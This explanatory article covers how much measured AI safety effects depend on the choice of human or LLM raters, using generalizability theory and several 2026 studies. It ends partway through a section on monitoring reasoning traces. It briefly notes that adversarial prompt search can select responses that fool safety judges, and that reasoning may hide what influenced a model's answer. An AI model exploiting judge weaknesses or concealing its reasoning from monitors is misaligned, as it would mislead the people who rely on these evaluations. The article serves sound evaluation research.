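# How much of a measured AI safety effect comes from the raters

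## What is a measured safety effect, and how do raters enter it?

A safety test of a large language model measures how often, or how badly, the model does something harmful, such as explaining how to build a weapon or deleting files it had no permission to touch. Most of these tests have no answer key. The model produces free text or a long record of actions, and a person or program, called a rater, labels or scores that output. The published result summarises these ratings, so it depends on the rater as well as the model, and a difference between two published results could come from either.

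### From prompts to a difference

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate, describes the usual routine. Testers give the system a set of prompts, record its responses, and run them through evaluator models that flag violations of a written standard. The share of responses that raters label harmful is the harmful-response rate. If the prompts are adversarial, meaning written to get around the model's refusal training, researchers usually call this share the attack success rate. Other tests use a graded scale and report a mean score.

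A safety effect is a difference between two of these numbers, either for two models or for one model before and after a change. In its jailbreak benchmark, for instance, MLCommons takes a model's rate of acceptable responses to ordinary test prompts and subtracts its rate under attack. When the scores are rates, the effect is given in percentage points. For mean scores, researchers often use Cohen's d, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If two means differ by half a point and the standard deviation is one point, d is 0.5.

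Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a typical measured safety effect. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 and several earlier models harmful requests from 16 policy areas, in seven languages, and measured the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% and Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34%, a safety effect of 1.67 percentage points in favour of the older model.

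Most of that gap came from questions about illegal substances. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail. In one test it declined to name an injection dose, then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic calls its grading of this test "deliberately conservative", and the grading flagged many such responses even though they discouraged drug use. A more lenient rater would presumably have passed some of them, which would probably have narrowed the gap. The 1.67 points are the difference between the two models under this one grading standard.

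People used to do most of this rating, and it took many of them. The hate speech corpus reanalysed in *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) needed 11,143 annotators to label 50,070 comments. Anthropic's policy experts still read transcripts in each risk area to describe what the numbers leave out, but LLM judges now do most of the rating. These are language models that receive a response and a description of what counts as harmful, then return a verdict. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) attributes their popularity to flexibility, since new instructions are enough to make a new rater.

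*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) used a panel of seven judges: two classifiers built to label unsafe content, four general-purpose language models with a classification prompt, and one that scores responses against a rubric on a continuous scale. Two of the judges run on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different instructions. They count as separate raters because a judge's prompt and settings are as much a part of it as the underlying model.

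The main reason for the move to model judges is volume. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit runs about 4,100 sessions per model, in which one model probes the model under test and a separate judge model scores the result on several dozen dimensions. That produces on the order of 100,000 scores for every model tested, too many for a panel of experts to produce before a release date. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluation bodies, cites both scalability and consistency, the ability to apply similar evaluations to different models. (The guidance mainly covers capability tests and excludes adversarial safety testing, but both reasons apply there too.) Using a single judge removes disagreement between raters from the data, but any biases that judge has still affect every score. The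 guidance also recommends that evaluators validate automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

### The score equation

The standard way to keep track of all this is to write each score as a sum:

score = average + model + item + rater + interactions + leftover error

An item is one prompt or one test scenario. For model *m*, item *i* and rater *r*, the same thing in symbols is

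$$Y_{mir} = \mu + M_m + I_i + R_r + (MI)_{mi} + (MR)_{mr} + (IR)_{ir} + e_{mir}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and every other term is a departure from it. $M_m$ is how much more harmful than average this model's responses are, which is the quantity a safety test is meant to measure. $I_i$ is larger for prompts that draw harmful responses out of most models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, sets out this structure for models, items and raters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a longer version with terms for the wording of the prompt and for temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's output is. A term's variance component is the spread it adds to the scores.

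The rater term $R_r$ is severity, a rater's constant tendency to score more strictly or more leniently than other raters. *MUSE* (2026), which presents a platform for safety testing, provides a clear example. Two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, labelled the same 190 items under identical instructions. GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of them as full compliance with the harmful request, and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%. The judges disagreed about that label on 14 items, and in all 14 only GPT-4o applied it. Those 14 items account for the entire 7.4-point difference.

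(The word can trip up anyone who reads across fields. A severe essay marker gives low marks, and in Sachdeva and Boudol's model a severe rater has a high threshold for calling something hateful and so flags *less*. In safety testing it is more natural to call a rater severe who flags more.)

The usual checks can miss large differences in severity between raters. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLM judges marked student essays, and their severities spanned 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Yet the judges' correlations with human scores all fell between .47 and .56. A correlation does not change when one rater adds a constant to every score, so an evaluator who looked only at correlations would have thought these judges nearly interchangeable. Safety transcripts differ from essays, but the same arithmetic applies to their scores.

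The rater-by-model interaction $(MR)_{mr}$ is the part of a rater's strictness that differs from one rated model to another. If a judge objects to refusals that go on to give practical detail, and only one of the models writes them, the judge will be stricter on that model than on the rest. A judge that is also one of the rated models raises a similar worry. *MUSE* rejected GPT-4o as its judge partly because GPT-4o was also one of the models under test. The item-by-rater interaction $(IR)_{ir}$ is the part of a rater's strictness that differs from one item to another, as when a judge is strict about drugs but relaxed about insults.

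The remaining term, $e_{mir}$, is random error. An LLM judge or a tired person may rate the same response differently the second time. If each rater rates each response only once, this noise can't be distinguished from an effect specific to that combination of model, item and rater. Only repeated trials can separate the two, as the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter explains for the simpler case of models and items. Averaging repeated ratings also reduces this noise, but it has no effect on severity or the interactions. Sunkavalli found that repeated calls made the essay judges' scores more stable but no more accurate.

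### Two judges and two models

An invented example shows why the rater terms need separate names. Two judges rate the same responses from models A and B, and flag these shares as harmful:

| | Model A | Model B | Gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Judge 2 | 25% | 35% | 10 points |

The judges are 15 points apart on the level of harm, with one finding model A harmful in 10% of cases and the other in 25%. Both put B 10 points above A, so their disagreement changes each model's estimated harm rate but not the difference between the models.

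Now suppose the budget allows only one judge per model. If Judge 1 rates A at 10% and Judge 2 rates B at 35%, the reported gap is 25 points, 15 of which come from the difference between the judges. If the judges are swapped, A gets 25% from Judge 2 and B gets 20% from Judge 1, so A, the safer model, looks worse by 5 points.

Even with a hundred thousand prompts, the gap would still be 25 points, with very narrow error bars. More generally, Messing points out that the usual way of estimating noise from LLM judges leaves out the choice of judge, so it understates the error, and this gets worse as the data grow.

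The equation shows where the 15 points come from. When one rater *r* scores both models on the same prompts, and there are enough prompts for the noise to average out, the gap is

$$(M_B - M_A) + \big[(MR)_{Br} - (MR)_{Ar}\big]$$

The term $R_r$ appears in both scores, so it cancels in the subtraction. If rater *r* scores A and a different rater *s* scores B, the gap also contains $R_s - R_r$, which in the example is 15 or −15 points, depending on which rater scores A.

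The interaction does not drop out. If one cell of the table changes so that Judge 2 flags 25% of both models, Judge 1 still finds a gap of 10 points and Judge 2 finds none. Both judges rated the same responses from each model, so the comparison is perfectly matched, but the size of the effect still depends on which judge the evaluator picked. The average of the two gaps is 5 points, which may be a reasonable estimate of what a typical judge would find, but it is based on only two judges.

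Much current practice relies on the cancellation. The International Network's guidance is to keep scoring criteria, rubrics and graders the same across models, and MLCommons requires identical evaluators on both sides of its jailbreak comparison. Anthropic describes the scores from its behavioural audit as "valuable primarily for comparing models". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its policies and graders change over time, so its scores should generally not be compared directly with those in older cards. This is sound advice about severity, but it does not address the interaction, which can be detected only by having a second rater score the same models.

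A rater's severity cancels exactly only on a scale where it is constant. Percentages stop at 0 and 100, so no rater can be 15 points stricter everywhere. For yes-or-no labels, statisticians therefore usually add the terms on the log-odds scale, where log-odds are the logarithm of the flagged share divided by the unflagged share. Sachdeva and Boudol do this with a many-facet Rasch model, in which a rater's severity is one of the terms that add up to the log-odds of a more hateful rating over the next one down.

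On the log-odds scale, a judge can be stricter by the same amount for both models and still find a larger gap in percentage points. Judge 1's odds of flagging a response from model A are 10 to 90, and Judge 2's are 25 to 75, three times as high. If Judge 2 also triples Judge 1's odds of 20 to 80 for model B, the new odds are 60 to 80, a rate of about 43%. Judge 2 then finds a gap of 18 points where Judge 1 found 10, but there is no interaction on the log-odds scale because the ratio of the odds for the two models is 2.25 for both judges. At realistic rates too, a judge with three times the odds of flagging would turn Anthropic's 1.67 points into about 4.2.

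### Reliability and validity

Everything so far concerns reliability, which is whether other raters, or the same rater on another day, would give the same result. Validity is whether the result is right. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which makes it reliable but wrong. A thermometer that jumps about at random is neither reliable nor valid. This is why measurement textbooks treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

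In the first version of the invented example, the judges agree on a 10-point gap. But suppose model B tends to explain at length why a request is dangerous, and both judges mistake the explanation for help. Then they agree on an effect that does not exist, and a third judge who made the same mistake would agree with them. Something similar happened in Sachdeva and Boudol's data. Nine LLM raters agreed well with each other on whether comments called for violence (.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But they used the five answer options out of order, so a higher option did not reliably mean a more violent comment.

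Adversarial testing makes shared mistakes more likely to matter. Someone developing an attack tries many prompts and keeps whatever the judge counts as a success, which selects for responses that fool the judge as well as responses that are actually harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that a reported rise in attack success may therefore reflect only the judge's false positives. It uses 6,442 responses with human-verified labels. Questions about validity call for such labels because they let an evaluator calculate a judge's sensitivity (the share of truly harmful responses it labels correctly) and specificity (the share of truly harmless responses it labels correctly). Messing likewise says that the equation can show how much the judges disagree, but that finding out which of them is correct requires outside ground truth.

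Sometimes no labels exist, for example when a public agency wants to compare models in a language that no benchmark covers. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, propose a substitute and try it on a set of Norwegian test scenarios. They check that scores differ in the expected direction between a safe model and an "abliterated" one, whose tendency to refuse has been removed. They also require that scores stay stable across reruns, and that differences due to the tested model outweigh those due to the judge and to the auditor model that runs the conversations. An instrument that passes can at least tell a very unsafe model from a safe one. The comparison with the abliterated model doesn't show whether the instrument is right about a two-point gap between two ordinary models, which is harder to establish.

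## How is the raters' share of a result calculated?

The score equation lists the possible sources of variation in scores, but not how much each contributes. Generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement, is the usual way to find out. It splits the variance of a set of scores among its sources, then predicts how precise other rating designs would be. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam set it out in a 1972 monograph. *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* (Brennan, 2017) calls that monograph the defining treatment and Brennan's own 2001 textbook the most extensive current one.

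The older approach, classical test theory, puts everything except the true score into a single error term, so it overestimates how much a longer test improves reliability. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025), a teaching module first printed in 1992, gives the example of an invented writing exam in which two raters mark three essays by each student, with a reliability of .74. The classical formula predicts that doubling the number of essays will raise this to .85. Generalizability theory predicts .82, because some of the error comes from the raters ranking the students differently, and having the same two raters mark more essays doesn't reduce that error. Similarly, adding prompts to a safety benchmark doesn't reduce this kind of error if the judge stays the same.

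### Estimating the components

The investigator first decides which raters and items would have been acceptable. Brennan calls this set the universe of admissible observations and lets the investigator define it. One investigator might accept only college instructors with a PhD in English as essay raters, while another might want high school teachers. Results for the first group may not hold for the second. For a safety test, the universe might be all trained human annotators, or every current frontier model with a given grading prompt.

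The evaluator then runs a generalizability study, or G study, to estimate the variance components. From here on, we use the notation of *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of how finely LLM-judged benchmarks can separate systems. The letter *s* stands for systems, *i* for items and *j* for judges. A system is a model together with its prompt and settings.

Brennan recommends a crossed design for the G study, in which every judge scores every system on every item. In a nested design, each system (or each item) has its own judges. An evaluator can use crossed data to predict the precision of both crossed and nested designs, but can't use nested data to predict the precision of a crossed design. If a judge has scored only one system, the evaluator can't separate the judge's general severity from their reaction to that system.

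Suppose four judges score ten systems on 50 items, once each, on a harm scale from 0 to 100. The evaluator first computes a mean square for each source of variance. For systems, this means taking each system's average, squaring its departure from the overall average, and adding up the squares. The evaluator multiplies the sum by the number of scores behind each average (here 200) and divides it by the degrees of freedom, the number of departures that are free to vary (here nine). For an interaction, the departures are from what the simpler averages would predict. With invented numbers, the results might be:

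| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|
| System (*s*) | 980 | (980 − 80 − 140 + 40) / 200 | 4 |
| Item (*i*) | 930 | (930 − 80 − 90 + 40) / 40 | 20 |
| Judge (*j*) | 3,190 | (3,190 − 140 − 90 + 40) / 500 | 6 |
| System by item (*si*) | 80 | (80 − 40) / 4 | 10 |
| System by judge (*sj*) | 140 | (140 − 40) / 50 | 2 |
| Item by judge (*ij*) | 90 | (90 − 40) / 10 | 5 |
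| Residual (*sij,e*) | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The evaluator subtracts because averages differ by chance even when there is no real difference between them. The system-by-judge mean square of 140 includes 40 of residual noise. The other 100 is 50 times the system-by-judge component, since each system-judge average covers 50 items. In the first row, chance in which items and judges were sampled spreads the systems' averages apart, so the evaluator subtracts the mean squares for both. Each contains the residual, so this removes the residual twice, and the evaluator adds it back once. Stanford AIMS Lab calls this the method of moments, which means setting each observed mean square equal to the value the model predicts and solving for the components.

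The other method is to fit a linear mixed model, which estimates all the components together, usually by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), and works better when scores are missing. Messing does this with standard software. Anand uses mean squares because they are quick to recompute hundreds of times, but concedes that REML is better for a single definitive fit. With mean squares, the estimate of a small component can be negative when chance puts its mean square below the residual. For benchmark results such as right-or-wrong answers, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses generalized linear mixed models, which can add the terms on a scale such as log-odds.

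In the invented study, the seven variance components sum to 87. Real differences between systems make up 4 of that, or just under 5%, and the three judge terms make up 13, or 15%. But these are shares of the variance of a single score, and a published result averages hundreds or thousands of scores.

### Projecting a new design

The second stage is the decision study, or D study, which needs no new data. The evaluator picks a number of items $n_i$ and a number of judges $n_j$, and divides each component by the number of items, judges or item-judge pairs that it averages over. When the same judges score all systems on the same items, the error in comparing the systems is the relative error:

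$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sij,e}}{n_i n_j}$$

Every term in it involves the system. Item difficulty, judge severity and the item-by-judge interaction cancel, as severity did for models A and B.

They don't cancel when the evaluator compares one system's score with a fixed standard, such as a rule that no more than 5% of responses may be harmful. That comparison has an absolute error, which adds the three missing terms:

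$$\sigma^2_\Delta = \sigma^2_\delta + \frac{\sigma^2_i}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_j}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ij}}{n_i n_j}$$

Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of variance that comes from real differences between systems:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_\delta} \qquad\qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_\Delta}$$

The first is the generalizability coefficient, or relative coefficient. The second is the index of dependability, or absolute coefficient. With the components from the invented study, three possible designs come out like this:

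| Items | Judges | Relative error | Relative coefficient | Absolute error | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.62 | 8.75 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.05 | 0.66 | 8.08 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 2.41 | 0.62 |

With 100 items and one judge, the relative error is 10/100 + 2/1 + 40/100 = 2.5. The judge's interaction with the systems accounts for 2.0 of that, so the raters' share of the error in the comparison is 80%, plus whatever part of the residual also comes from the judge. This share is much larger than the component's 2 out of 87 because averaging over items has shrunk nearly everything else.

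Multiplying the items by ten leaves the 2.0 unchanged. Moving from one judge to four cuts it to 0.5 and takes 400 judge calls per system, compared with 1,000 for the tenfold increase in items. The absolute coefficient is lower throughout because one judge's severity alone adds 6 to the error. With four judges it is still only 0.62, so a panel good enough to compare these systems may be a poor way to check any of them against a threshold.

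The variance of the gap between two systems is twice the relative error, so the gap's standard error is 2.2 points in the first design and 1.2 in the third. Anand multiplies the standard error by 1.96 and calls the result the minimum detectable difference, although a true gap of exactly that size would reach statistical significance only about half the time. This difference is 4.4 points for the first design, 4.0 for the second and 2.3 for the third. An evaluator who resampled the items but ignored the choice of judge would get 2.0 points for the first design instead of 4.4. In Anand's own data, error bars made this way were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

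Results for the chat benchmark MT-Bench in *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the difference between the two kinds of error. Five models judged one another's answers. When one judge scored one response per scenario, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance of a model's benchmark score. But Zhu and colleagues estimated the variance separately for each tested model, so this figure combines severity with the interaction. The interaction alone was large enough to reverse a comparison. GPT-5.2 scored itself 0.47 points above Gemini 3 Flash on a ten-point scale, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 placed GPT-5.2 below Gemini by 0.19 points.

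The formulas change when judges are nested within systems or items. If each system in the invented case has its own judge, differences in the judges' severity stay in the comparison, the relative error rises to 8.55, and the coefficient for 100 items drops from 0.62 to 0.32. Nesting judges within items raises the coefficient instead. In Brennan's writing exam, switching from two raters who mark everything to a different pair for each essay question raises it from .74 to .76, because the quirks of six raters average out better than those of two. An evaluator could likewise split the 100 items among four judges, 25 each, with each judge scoring every system on its own items. That brings the coefficient to 0.80 with no more calls than a single judge would need.

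### The object of measurement

In all these figures, the object of measurement is the system, meaning that the study is meant to detect differences between systems. A content moderation team might instead use the same scores to find out which individual responses are harmful, which would make the response the object. Differences between items then become part of the signal, which grows from 4 to 34 (*s* + *i* + *si*) in the invented case. The error for a single judge is everything that makes judges disagree about particular responses, 2 + 5 + 40 = 47. The coefficient is 0.42 with one judge and 0.74 with four, and it no longer depends on the number of items.

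A coefficient for one object of measurement is weak evidence about the coefficient for another. Judges may agree well about which responses are harmful, because some prompts lead to obviously worse responses than others, but still disagree about which of two similar systems is safer.

Anand argues that the system should be the object because people use benchmarks to compare systems, and that earlier applications to language models used the item instead and so measured annotation quality. This fairly describes Messing's safety analysis, where each prompt-response pair is an item. *Knowledge without Wisdom (2026)* also uses a combination of item and observation as its object. Anand's description doesn't fit the other study he cites, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), which measured 30 students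 of Chinese. Those students occupy the same place in the equations as Anand's systems.

Still, the main argument holds. With the system as the object, the interaction between the thing measured and the instrument is $\sigma^2_{sj}/n_j$, which has no $n_i$ in it. As the items increase without limit, the coefficient for a single judge approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

and can't go higher. In the invented case this ceiling is 4/6, or 0.67, so 1,000 items had already bought nearly everything that items can buy.

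Anand measured the ceiling with 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations), nine judges and four sets of items. Three sets came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, which test general chat ability, and Anand chose the fourth for how well it separates systems. The judges scored single responses from 0 to 5. The ceilings ranged from 0.600 on MT-Bench to 0.792 on Arena-Hard, all below the conventional target of 0.8. The same algebra applies to safety benchmarks, but the ceilings may differ because none of these sets is a safety benchmark.

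Each judge scored each response three times. Anand concludes that you can't compute a single-run design's noise floor from its own data, because a single run can't separate the three-way interaction from random noise. That is slightly too strong, because you can calculate the design's relative error from the sum of the interaction and the noise. Repeated runs show how much of that sum more runs would remove. If 30 of the residual 40 in the invented case were interaction and 10 were noise, tripling the runs would reduce only the 10 that is noise.

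Repeats are also easy to get wrong. Anand's calls went through a gateway that stored earlier answers, so at first 99.8% of the repeats came back byte-for-byte identical. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

The ceiling depends heavily on the scoring method. When Anand replaced the generic rubric on MT-Bench with the benchmark's own template, ten-point scale and reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data. Asking judges which of two responses was better raised it to 0.986, though in a small trial with 11 systems and four judges. This method introduced a new bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. A preference between two responses also doesn't show whether either is harmful, so it can't replace a harmful-response rate.

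The choice of systems matters as much, because systems that differ widely have a large $\sigma^2_s$, which makes any test look reliable. When Anand restricted the MT-Bench data to ten frontier models, the systems' share of the variance fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. Treating the model as the object of measurement, rather than the model with a particular prompt, lowered the MT-Bench ceiling from 0.600 to 0.404. The minimum detectable difference leaves out $\sigma^2_s$, which is one reason to prefer it.

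Anand compared these differences with improvements claimed in other papers. All 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench were smaller than the minimum detectable difference, which was 0.54 points at the benchmark's usual 80 items. Their median was 0.17 points after conversion to the same 0–5 scale. This is weaker evidence against those papers than it seems, because Anand estimated the interaction from systems ranging from 2024 models to the current frontier, while a paper that reports an improvement often compares two versions of one system. A judge's preferences probably affect both versions in much the same way, so more of the interaction would cancel than the formula assumes. This also applies to a safety effect measured before and after a change to one model.

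Human raters also have a ceiling, and it may be lower than the one for LLM judges. In a summarisation dataset that Anand analysed, the rater-by-system variance was 0.07 to 0.13 times the system variance for LLM judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers.

### Can a few chosen judges stand for all judges?

The formulas above treat judges as random, meaning that those in the study represent a larger set the evaluator might have used. The alternative is to treat them as fixed. Huebner, Skar and Huang explain in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* that a facet (a source of error, such as raters or items) is fixed when the study includes all of its conditions, or when a repeat of the study would use the same ones.

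With fixed judges, a judge's reaction to a particular system stops counting as error and becomes part of the result. The term $\sigma^2_{sj}/n_j$ moves into the numerator:

$$E\rho^2_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}/n_j}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}/n_j + \sigma^2_{si}/n_i + \sigma^2_{sij,e}/(n_i n_j)}$$

For 100 items and one judge, this is 6/6.5, or 0.92, compared with 0.62 when the judge was treated as random. The scores are identical, but 0.92 applies only to the narrower claim that this judge would separate the systems in much the same way on new items, not to whether another judge would. An evaluator can't treat both items and judges as fixed, because the error would then be zero by definition, and Brennan points out that no measurement is that precise.

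If an evaluation uses only one judge, its analysis treats that judge as fixed, whether or not the evaluator intended it. Without a second judge, the data can't show which differences between systems are peculiar to the first, so the analysis counts them all as real. Brennan calls this "the problem of one" and gives automated essay-scoring engines as an example. Repeating the study with more essays, or running many studies that each use a single engine, doesn't help, because each study still lacks a second engine for comparison. A smaller additional study with at least two engines can help, even if it only approximates the missing component.

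Researchers have differed on whether to treat LLM judges as a random sample or a fixed panel. Song and colleagues treat their seven AI raters as random, calling them "representative samples" of a larger universe, but they also say they picked the seven deliberately, and four are versions of ChatGPT. Messing treats judges as fixed because evaluators choose them deliberately, though the projected error bars still allow for new judges. When the target is a fixed panel, those bars are too wide, covering the true value 99 to 100% of the time instead of 95%.

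Zhu and colleagues define the right answer as the average of their five-judge panel. If an evaluator draws $K$ judges from a panel of $K_{\text{tot}}$, the variance due to the draw is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_\gamma}{K} \cdot \frac{K_{\text{tot}} - K}{K_{\text{tot}} - 1}$$

where $\sigma^2_\gamma$ is the variance of the judges' departures from the panel average. The second factor is a finite-population correction, and it brings the variance to zero when the whole panel takes part. Under the random model, five judges would still leave a fifth of the judge variance. The zero depends on the definition of the right answer, and any bias that all five judges share goes straight into it.

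LLM judges come from a handful of companies, and judges from one company tend to resemble each other. Anand found that five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, after adjusting for how they used the scale. The usual formula divides the judge variance by the number of judges as if each were an independent draw, so a panel from one family looks more precise than it is.

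Treating judges as random is still the better default for a published safety effect. A company that tracks its own models with one unchanging judge can reasonably treat that judge as fixed. Brennan allows something similar for the owner of a scoring engine, but notes that a user may legitimately care how any single engine would perform. Readers of a safety report are more like the user. They want to know whether model B is more harmful than model A, and an answer that depends on one company's choice of judge is of little use to them. Treating judges as random allows for that choice, though only roughly when the judges are a convenience sample.

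### How firm are the components?

The components are estimates, and some of them rest on very little. In the invented G study, only four judges inform the estimate of severity and only ten systems inform the estimate of system variance. If the effects follow normal distributions, and the other mean squares are taken as exact, the approximate 95% intervals are:

| Component | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
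|---|---|---|
| Judge severity (*j*) | 6 | 1.7 to 88 |
| System (*s*) | 4 | 1.4 to 15 |
| System by judge (*sj*) | 2 | 0.95 to 4.4 |

The interaction is estimated most precisely because it draws on 40 combinations of system and judge, but its interval alone would allow a single-judge ceiling anywhere from 0.48 to 0.81. Severity is almost unknown, so any absolute coefficient from four judges is little more than a guess.

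Real studies have the same problem. Even with 42 systems, Anand's interval for the system variance was wider than the estimate, although the minimum detectable difference was precise to about 7% either way. Messing had only three judges for a safety benchmark and refitted the analysis with each one left out. The judge-related share of the variance was 73% with all three judges and ranged from 68% to 83% with one left out. *Knowledge without Wisdom* draws many plausible sets of components from a Bayesian model and computes its coefficients from them, so the coefficients reflect the uncertainty in the components.

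None of these intervals accounts for uncertainty about which judges belong in the universe. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of another judge served through a different provider. Without those three, the MT-Bench ceiling rose from 0.600 to 0.798, which is outside Anand's 95% interval for all nine (0.46 to 0.72), and the ceiling exceeded 0.8 on the other three sets of items. Anand therefore uses the six current models as the main universe, and argues that a reliability figure is undetermined unless the set of judges is stated.

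## How much do LLM judges move the results of safety tests?

Published estimates of the share of variation in safety scores that comes from LLM judges range from about an eighth to almost three quarters. The studies used different tests and judges, but much of the spread arises because each study calculated the judges' share of a different total.

### The average score on one benchmark

The highest figure is Messing's 73%. Messing collected responses to 36 demonstration prompts from AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, from one model each in the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Grok families. After Messing dropped three refusals, 141 prompt-response pairs remained. Three LLM judges then labelled each pair safe or unsafe several times and under several wordings of the judging prompt.

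Messing breaks down the variance of the benchmark's mean score, meaning how much that score would vary if someone repeated the test with other judges, wordings and items. Differences in the judges' severity account for 43.8% of this variance. The item-by-judge interaction adds 16.7%, and judges reacting differently to the same change of wording adds 12.4%. Differences between items within a hazard category account for 20.8%. Random variation between repeated calls is large for a single item but accounts for less than 0.5% of the variance in the mean.

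These shares are for an average over three judges. With one judge, each of the three judge terms would be three times as large and the items' contribution would stay the same, so the judges would account for about 89%.

The judges labelled 94% of responses safe. Most of the variation comes from the other 6%, which were borderline cases where the judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate.

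Messing's total has no separate term for the rated models. Each prompt-response pair counts as an item, so if Grok's responses really were worse than Claude's, that difference would be part of the variation among items, whose contribution to the error shrinks as the average covers more items. The 73% is therefore a share of the error in one pooled average, and it does not measure how much of the gap between Grok and Claude came from the judges. Messing says the analysis does not capture interactions between judges and rated models.

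It also doesn't describe the published AILuminate scores. Since version 1.2 the benchmark has used a single evaluator that MLCommons trained for the purpose and that always gives the same verdict on the same response. (MLCommons also funds Messing's salary.)

### One judge, twelve prompts

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept the judge model fixed and changed only its instructions. Six models each responded once to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every response under 12 prompts. Half of the prompts told the judge to break the response into claims and check each one, and the other half asked for an overall verdict. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings, and all 12 prompts defined harm as specific,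 actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour.

The harmful-response rates varied as follows:

| Rated model | Lowest rate | Average | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 26.2% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 16.0% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 14.1% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 10.5% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% |

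Most of this movement came from seemingly trivial changes in wording. The judge flagged 17.8% of DeepSeek's responses when the judge's system prompt began "Perform claim-level analysis of AI responses", and 35.1% when it began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses". Having the judge check claims instead of giving an overall verdict changed the average rate by only about three percentage points.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Messing, who found that the wording of the prompt explained less than 0.5% of the variance by itself. Messing had three judges, and could separate that general effect from a wording's effect on one particular judge, which was the 12.4% above. Zhang's main analysis has only one judge, so it can't separate the two, and other judges might react to the same 12 prompts quite differently.

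Zhang also ran a smaller comparison of judge models, in which GLM-5 was probably more lenient than Sonnet. GLM-5 flagged 14.2% of responses on average, while Sonnet flagged 17.0% on the same four prompts. GLM-5 looks like the strictest judge in the overall averages, where Sonnet is at 7.9% and MiniMax M2 at 8.6%, because it received only the third wording of each prompt, which also produced the highest rates with Sonnet.

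The type of request mattered even more than the wording. For copyright requests, the share of responses flagged as harmful varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts. These requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so that variation alone could move the overall rate by about ten points. Zhang attributes the variation to responses whose harmfulness is open to interpretation, such as paraphrases of protected text. The definition of harm probably also contributed, because "actionable information" fits a bomb recipe better than a copied page of a novel.

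At the other extreme, the rate for harassment requests did not vary at all. This is weak evidence of agreement because there were only 25 such requests, and the judge found no harmful responses to them under any prompt. Cybercrime is a better example of a stable category, since the judge flagged 15% of those responses on average and the rate could have varied much more than the 3.5 points it did.

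Zhang had no human labels, so the results can't show which of the 12 prompts was most accurate. Sonnet was both the judge and one of the rated models. It gave itself the third-highest harm rate, which doesn't suggest much leniency. GLM-5 and MiniMax M2 judged responses with some of the same prompts, but Zhang doesn't report the harm rates they gave each rated model, so their ratings can't show whether Sonnet favoured itself.

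### When judges answer different questions

Other classifiers may disagree because they measure different things. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and some safety researchers hope to monitor models by reading it. This works better if the model acknowledges in its working what influenced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examined how much the measured rate of such acknowledgments depends on the classifier.

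The experiment gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints towards a wrong answer. A hint might be a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, and had three classifiers decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

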